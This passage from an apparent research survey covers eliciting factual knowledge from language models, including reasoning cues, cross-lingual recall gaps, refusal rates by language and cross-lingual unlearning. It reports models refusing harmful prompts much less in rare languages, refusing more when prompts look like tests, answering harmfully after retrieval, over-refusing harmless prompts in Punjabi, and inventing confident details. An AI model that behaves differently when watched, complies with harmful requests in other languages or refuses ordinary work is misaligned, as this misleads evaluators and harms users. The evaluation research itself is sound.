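Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to write such cues. Given a question and a few relevant but insufficient facts, the model added facts of its own. A copy without this training then answered using the expanded list, and the first model earned a reward when the answer was right. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised scores by 5.9 to 8.2 points on three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

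On three sets of single-fact questions, which the model hadn't trained on, the gains were only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from supplying missing steps, so the results are weaker evidence that cues help a model recall an isolated fact.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

When a model writes its own cues, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning by running the model again with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, but 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

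Difficult questions probably explain much of this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in its reasoning and its answer. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

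The effect on any given question seems much smaller than the overall figures suggest. It is also less certain, because some success rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random noise in such rates flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect.

Keeping only attempts that contained facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The fact-checker didn't supply the answers, but it could search the web to decide which of the model's attempts to keep, so this isn't pure elicitation.

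### Why more reasoning often doesn't help

These results seem to conflict with those in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave 14 models more time to reason about factual questions and found no consistent improvement for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

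The two findings are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help, but that the gains level off as reasoning gets longer. For example, when they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points, but doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens added nothing.

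Longer reasoning also made some models more willing to guess. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one case, it first suggested that an event was "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the wrong date.

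Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. If nothing in a question helps someone infer the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, further computation by the same model can't add new information about the answer. This supports treating reasoning as a way to elicit such facts rather than teach them.

How a model reasons may affect its recall more than how long it reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling models that already reasoned to think step by step significantly improved their factual recall, but not their mathematics. Developers train these models largely on tasks such as mathematics, so the models may never have learned to use reasoning well to recall facts.

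Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to trivia questions. Scores rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA, the set they trained on, and by 4.2% on Natural Questions, but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA. Some of the TriviaQA gain may reflect practice with that kind of question. The small gain on SimpleQA resembles Yang and colleagues' result on the same set, where models rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

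### Scores taken with reasoning switched off

Evaluators sometimes switch reasoning off to save time and money, or to compare a model with older ones that can't reason. The score then measures what the model can recall immediately. If the model normally reasons before it answers, this score is lower than both its default score and its best score.

With reasoning off, GPT-5 met WikiProfile's strict standard for 61.8% of the facts. Counting facts it knew either with or without reasoning raised this to 84.1%, so the score without reasoning understated its knowledge by at least 22 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 45.1% to 64.8% when counted the same way.

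Testing one model with reasoning and another without it can reverse their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning scored slightly higher than GPT-5 without it, even though GPT-5 had encoded more of the facts and led by about 19 points when both could reason. A low score with reasoning off is also poor evidence of what a model knows about a specialised subject, where many of the facts are likely to be rare. If the pattern in WikiProfile holds outside Wikipedia, reasoning helps most with rare facts.

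Even with reasoning on, GPT-5 failed to recall about 13% of the facts it had encoded. Evaluators can look for such facts by also asking the model to complete passages on the subject, provided they check how often it can infer the endings. Counting wrong answers separately from declined questions also matters, because reasoning can increase both correct answers and confident guesses. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running all of WikiProfile on a leading model costs about $500, and using fewer samples or dropping the multiple-choice questions would reduce that substantially.

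## Facts and refusals that change with the language of the question

A model can recall a fact when asked in one language and miss it in another. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right founding year for Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, when asked in Hindi, but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. Refusals also vary between languages, so the same model can score differently on a test of hazardous knowledge depending on the language used.

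### Asking the same question in two languages

Evaluators measure a cross-lingual gap with parallel questions, which ask for the same fact in different languages:

gap = accuracy in the source language − accuracy in the target language

The source language is the language the fact was originally written in. The questions cover the same facts in each language, so the gap can't come from one language having more obscure questions, although a poor translation can still make a question harder.

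Some of the gap comes from poorer reading rather than poorer recall. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models articles that contained the answers, so the models didn't need to recall anything. Only the language of the articles changed, and the models always answered in English. Their scores, based on word overlap with a reference answer, were about 17% lower on average when the articles were in 16 other languages than when they were in English. A one-line question is easier to understand than an article, so the loss on a knowledge test may be smaller.

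Where memory is the problem, a low score in one language has three main explanations. The fact may be missing from the weights, which is the only case where the score is a fair measure of the model's knowledge. The fact may be tied to the language the model learned it in, so a model trained on text about a Korean dish only in Korean may need Korean words as a cue. Or the right answer may be the most likely output in both languages but less likely in one of them, so the model writes wrong answers more often in that language.

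### Questions answered in only one language

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English. Each model answered both versions of each question, so it could get both right, only the original, only the translation, or neither. The table shows the share of each outcome for questions that depend on knowledge of a particular region, with every language weighted equally. The shares for "both" and "neither" are calculated from the reported accuracies.

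| Model | Right in both | Only in the local language | Only in English | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.9% | 12.7% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

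The leading models did better in the local language, while most open-weight models did better in English. If these questions had been asked only in English, GPT-5.5 would have scored 69.6%, 7.2 points lower than in the local languages.

Guessing explains part of the figures in the middle two columns. A model that guessed at random and independently in each language would be right only in English on 19% of questions and only in the local language on another 19%. But guessing would raise both columns equally, so the difference between them is better evidence than either column alone. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, that difference is 9.8 points in favour of the local language.

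Bad translations could also make the English versions harder. Romanou and colleagues' categories allow a rough check. Some questions, such as those on mathematics and physics, have the same answer everywhere, so local knowledge can't explain a higher score on them in the local language. The next table shows how many points higher each model scored in the local language than in English.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Well-documented regional facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
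|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |

The advantage was about the same for mathematics and physics as for regional facts that are also well documented in English, such as major historical events. It was five to eight points larger for regional facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and cooking terms. We would expect this if models had learned those facts in the local language and needed that language as a cue. But the names of customs and dishes are also hard to translate, so translation may still account for part of the difference.

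Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, found the same pattern in two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On local questions in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, the models scored 5 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English translation. Kang and Kim then kept the questions in English but told the models to think in the original language and answer in English. This raised scores by 0.3 to 3.2 points and closed at most about 30% of the gap, on the Chinese questions with Gemini. The instruction contained no facts, so it can't have taught the models the answers, but it may have been a clue to which country a question was about.

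Llama 3.1 8B missed 57.5% of the regional questions in the local language after getting them right in English. For questions with the same answer everywhere, the figure was 54.2%, so most of the loss reflects general difficulty with the language rather than regional facts that the model can recall only in English. Among open-weight models, Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrows as models get larger.

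Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which their 23 models as a group scored no better than chance in either language, because the models probably lack those facts altogether. These made up 13.6% of questions about fixed regional facts, but 34.2% of those from Ghana and 30.0% of those from Nigeria. For both countries, the models did significantly worse than chance on about half of these questions. Models that simply didn't know the answers would score near chance, so some of the questions may have misleading options, faulty translations or wrong answer keys.

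### Wrong answers or scattered answers

Piratla and colleagues analyse the gap between languages statistically. If the model cannot access a fact in the target language, its answers there should be biased, meaning they centre on a different answer from the one it gives in the source language. Such a model might guess almost any year for the founding of Kreeda Bharti, which was in 1992. If the model is only less confident in the target language, its answers should scatter more widely around the same centre.

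In their model of low confidence, the target language flattens the probabilities of the answers without changing their order:

P(answer in target language) ∝ P(answer in source language)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

Bias makes a different answer the most probable. A single answer isn't enough to tell bias from scatter, because both produce errors. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one separates them, because this removes scatter but not bias.

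Suppose there are five plausible years for the opening of a library. In the source language, the model gives the right year a probability of 96% and each of the others 1%. In the target language, it gives one year 60% and each of the others 10%. The year given 60% may be the right one (scatter) or a wrong one (bias).

| Case | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with the most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
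| Source language | 96% | almost 100% |
| Target language, scattered answers | 60% | 95% |
| Target language, biased answers | 10% | 1% |

Voting cuts the gap from 36 points to about 5 when answers are scattered, but widens the gap from 86 points to about 99 when answers are biased.

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic, which is based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and from a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. For ECLeKTic, they converted the free-text answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, averaged the vectors for each language, and measured the distance between the averages. For MMLU, they compared how often the model chose each option.

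On both tests, the difference between languages shrank steadily as the number of answers rose from one to ten. The researchers estimate that the two languages had the same centre on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of MMLU questions. Answers in the two languages also agreed more often when the model was confident in the source language, as the low-confidence account predicts.

These percentages somewhat overstate the case because they cover all the questions, including many on which the answers may never have differed between languages. If a model's answers matched on 85% of questions before voting and 95% after it, scatter would explain only two-thirds of the original mismatches. The same wrong answer in two languages also counts as agreement, because the answers are compared with each other and not with the truth.

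An evaluator who uses greedy decoding instead of voting to reduce noise may turn a scattered answer into a consistently wrong one. When asked about Kreeda Bharti at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, very close to the right year.

Piratla and colleagues also tried adding translations of the question to the prompt, leaving out any in the same script as the source language. With five translations, the share of ECLeKTic questions that a model got right in both languages rose by 3.5 to 12 points. It rose from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The translations added no new facts, so the gains came from knowledge that the models' default scores hadn't shown. An evaluator using this method would need reliable translations.

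Names seem to cause much of the gap between languages. When the researchers kept the names in a translated question in their original spelling, about two-thirds of the gap disappeared for Gemini 2.0 models. This suggests that the models often had the fact but were less sure which person or place the question referred to.

### Persian questions about names the model had never read in Persian

If scatter were the whole explanation, a model should usually favour the right answer in any language it can read. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this with a small model trained on English, which they trained further on Persian text. For some versions, they first removed every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 test facts, so those versions could have learned the facts only from English.

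For each fact, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of five completed sentences, one true and four false. They chose false answers close to the true one, such as other cities in the same region, so that a vague association wouldn't be enough to identify it.

| Persian text used in training | Persian accuracy, all facts | Persian accuracy, facts answered correctly in English |
|---|---|---|
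| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Only sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| Full text | 46.6% | 59.7% |

The model that had never read the names in Persian scored 39.9% on facts it knew in English. A model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, which is a better baseline for guessing than the nominal 20%. Correcting for this baseline suggests that only about 17% of the facts carried over from English [(39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5)]. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower the score, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause of the low score.

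Facts were more likely to carry over from English to Persian if the English text mentioned their subjects often. In Persian, the model scored 41.5% on facts it knew in English about world-famous subjects, which had a median of 196,000 mentions. It scored 25.0%, no better than guessing, on facts about Persian subjects, which had a median of 284 mentions. When asked about the Persian subjects in English, it scored 21.1%. It probably never learned most of these facts in either language, so its low scores on them were accurate.

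The model answered 60.6% of the questions about famous subjects correctly in English, so it had stored many of the facts, but it usually couldn't use them in Persian. Removing the names from the Persian text had also removed any chance for the model to learn their Persian spellings. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in sentences that revealed nothing about the facts, accuracy fell further, perhaps because the sentences were so repetitive.

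In Piratla and colleagues' terms, these failures were bias. The researchers always took the most probable of the five sentences, so random variation between samples could not have caused them.

The two results are compatible if confidence carries over between languages only once a model is large enough and has been trained on enough text in both. Oji and colleagues' models had 572 million parameters, far fewer than the ones Piratla and colleagues tested. Large models may also handle unfamiliar spellings better. In one example from Piratla and colleagues, a model correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, an Indian pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although they found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. They also warn that their explanation may not apply to languages that are rare in the training data, where facts are most likely to be missing.

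### Telling true claims from false ones

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used a probe to estimate how much of the gap between languages comes from missing knowledge. They asked eight open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether each of 1,500 claims was true or false. Half the claims were true, and each claim existed in the same eight languages. A claim's score was the logit for "TRUE" minus the logit for "FALSE".

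They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

AUROC = P(score of a true claim > score of a false claim)

If two true claims score 3 and 1, and two false claims score 2 and 0, the true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't penalise a model for leaning towards "TRUE" in one language, because only the order of the scores matters.

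Llama-3B's answers separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to chance. A linear probe trained on the model's activations reached 0.871 on the same Arabic claims, so the activations contained information that was almost completely missing from its answers.

That was the most extreme case. Averaged over all eight models, AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of about 0.046. Ahmad and colleagues divided it by comparing the models' answers with the probes:

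| | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Loss between the probe and the model's answer | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

The probes did slightly worse outside English, which accounts for 0.026 of the gap and suggests that the models had stored less knowledge in other languages or stored it less clearly. The other 0.021 comes from the models making poorer use of what the probes could find. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

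The split is only approximate. A linear probe can miss nonlinear information or learn shortcuts. About two-thirds of the claims concerned twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so a probe might learn which pairs of places sound plausible together. Some of the translations were also unnatural. In Polish, for example, names appeared in the wrong grammatical case, which could lower a model's score even if the model had learned the fact.

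Ahmad and colleagues then tried to repair the poor read-out with a method they call RoSh, which shifts and rotates a model's activations in one language to line up with those in English:

h′ = (h − average in Arabic) · R + average in English

Here h is the activations and R is a rotation. The researchers fitted R to 750 claims in both languages and tested it on the other 750. They used truth labels only to choose which layers to change, not to fit R.

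The method raised Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841, and across the eight models it closed an average of 75% of the gap with English. It applies the same rotation to every claim in a language, so the rotation could not have supplied the answers to the test claims. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of claims, performance fell well below that of the unchanged models.

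Most models had less to recover. The gap exceeded 0.1 only in the two smallest models and was between 0.006 and 0.040 in the others. The method didn't always work either. In Arabic, the correction raised DeepSeek-67B's AUROC only from 0.642 to 0.658.

### Refusal rates in different languages

A model that answers a hazardous question in one language may refuse it in another. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured this with the same harmful prompts in 23 languages. Three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused an average of 87.9% of the prompts in languages that are common on the web, 78.9% in less common ones and 43.9% in rare ones such as Yoruba and Khmer. The drop from common to rare languages was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and smallest for Gemma-2-9B, from 94.5% to 70.3%.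 The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the rare languages, so they were not refusing at random.

Refusal rates can rise or fall outside English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% of harmful prompts in English and 93.0% in Kannada, a language of southern India, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada.

Those rates come from prompts presented as ordinary use. When the prompts made clear that they were part of an evaluation, Qwen3-32B refused 91.5% of them in English and 88.9% in Kannada, and the difference fell from 17 points to under 3. A safety test that is obviously a test could therefore miss most of the difference between languages.

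*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human annotators made the final decision on what counted as a refusal, also found that safeguards were generally weaker outside English. But the results for the two models tested differed by up to 31 points in Swahili, so language alone doesn't determine how a model behaves.

Refusals of harmless questions also vary by language. According to *IndicSafe* (2026), Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, so refusals could explain most of a low score in that language, even on a safe subject. Refusals are much rarer on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them across nine languages and 2.0% in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. A refusal rate of 2% could change a medical knowledge score only slightly.

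The prompts in these studies asked for many kinds of harmful help and were not knowledge-test questions, so the rates may not apply to WMDP. Chat models also rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, so changing the language can affect refusals less in that format.

### Unlearning in one language and testing in another

Most unlearning experiments, including those on WMDP, use English for both training and testing. If unlearning only stops a model from recalling a fact when asked in English, the model might still recall it when asked in another language.

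Tests on other kinds of content suggest that a model can unlearn something in one language and still retain it in another. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested unlearning of private information and social biases and found that the effect mostly stayed in the language used for the unlearning, though it carried over partly between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise describes limited transfer when earlier researchers unlearned content in English and tested it in other languages.

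*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning carried over better between languages that shared a script or belonged to the same family. It could also carry over more strongly in one direction than in the other, which the amount of each language in the pretraining data helped explain.

An evaluator needs the original model's score in each language to calculate a recovered share. Gemma2-9B, one of the models in that study, was taught the test facts in English and, before any unlearning, scored 97 in English, 86 in German and 12 in Chinese. A score of 12 in Chinese after unlearning in English would therefore not show whether the unlearning had carried over, because the model could barely answer in Chinese to begin with.

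None of these three studies measured hazardous knowledge. Still, the results are a good reason to test an unlearned model in several languages before concluding that its knowledge is gone. If an unlearned model scores much higher in French than in English, the extra correct answers probably come from knowledge it still stores, since translating a question doesn't supply the answer.

### How refusal and competence affect the score together

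A change of language can make a model refuse less and also make it worse at answering. If refusals count as wrong answers, the first effect raises the score and the second lowers it. Each score in the table is the share of prompts answered, taken from the measured refusal rates, multiplied by an invented accuracy. This accuracy is 70% before the change of language and either 70% or 20% after it.

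| Models and languages | Score before | Score after, accuracy 70% | Score after, accuracy 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9B models, common to rare languages | 8.5% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, English to Kannada | 13.4% | 25.3% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, English to Kannada | 19.7% | 4.9% | 1.4% |

In the first row, refusals fall so far that the score rises even if the model loses most of its accuracy. Qwen3-32B's score could rise or fall, and the break-even accuracy is about 37%. Gemma-3-27B's score falls in both cases because it refuses more in Kannada. The calculation assumes that refusals are unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

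Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found changes in both directions. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, along with a relevant web page that the model could choose to open. The table shows how often models gave a harmful answer after opening the page.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four languages rarer on the web |
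|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |
| Four open models, 3–14B parameters | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |

In languages other than English, the closed models were more likely to give a harmful answer than they were in English, and the small open models were less likely to. The models also opened the page more often in those languages, so the percentages for English and the other languages are based on different sets of requests. But the changes went in the same directions when the researchers counted only requests for which a model had also opened the page in English.

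In the four rarer languages, the small models' estimated refusal rate stayed at about 25% of answers, so they had not become more cautious. But the share of answers that failed to address the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate check, these models correctly summarised the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the rarer languages.

Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the small models gave harmful answers to 67.9% of requests in English and 71.0% in the rarer languages when they understood the request. When they did not, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the rarer languages. Another language model sorted the responses into refusals and failures without a human check, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a test that recorded only harmful and harmless answers would have made the small models look safer, although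 they had mostly failed to understand the request.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also found that some answers scored as less harmful outside English even when the model didn't refuse, and attributed this to weaker competence. A limit on answer length made the effect look larger. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so the limit cut off more of their answers. The same could happen in a free-text knowledge test, where a model might start a correct answer in Hindi but lose the mark because it ran out of tokens.
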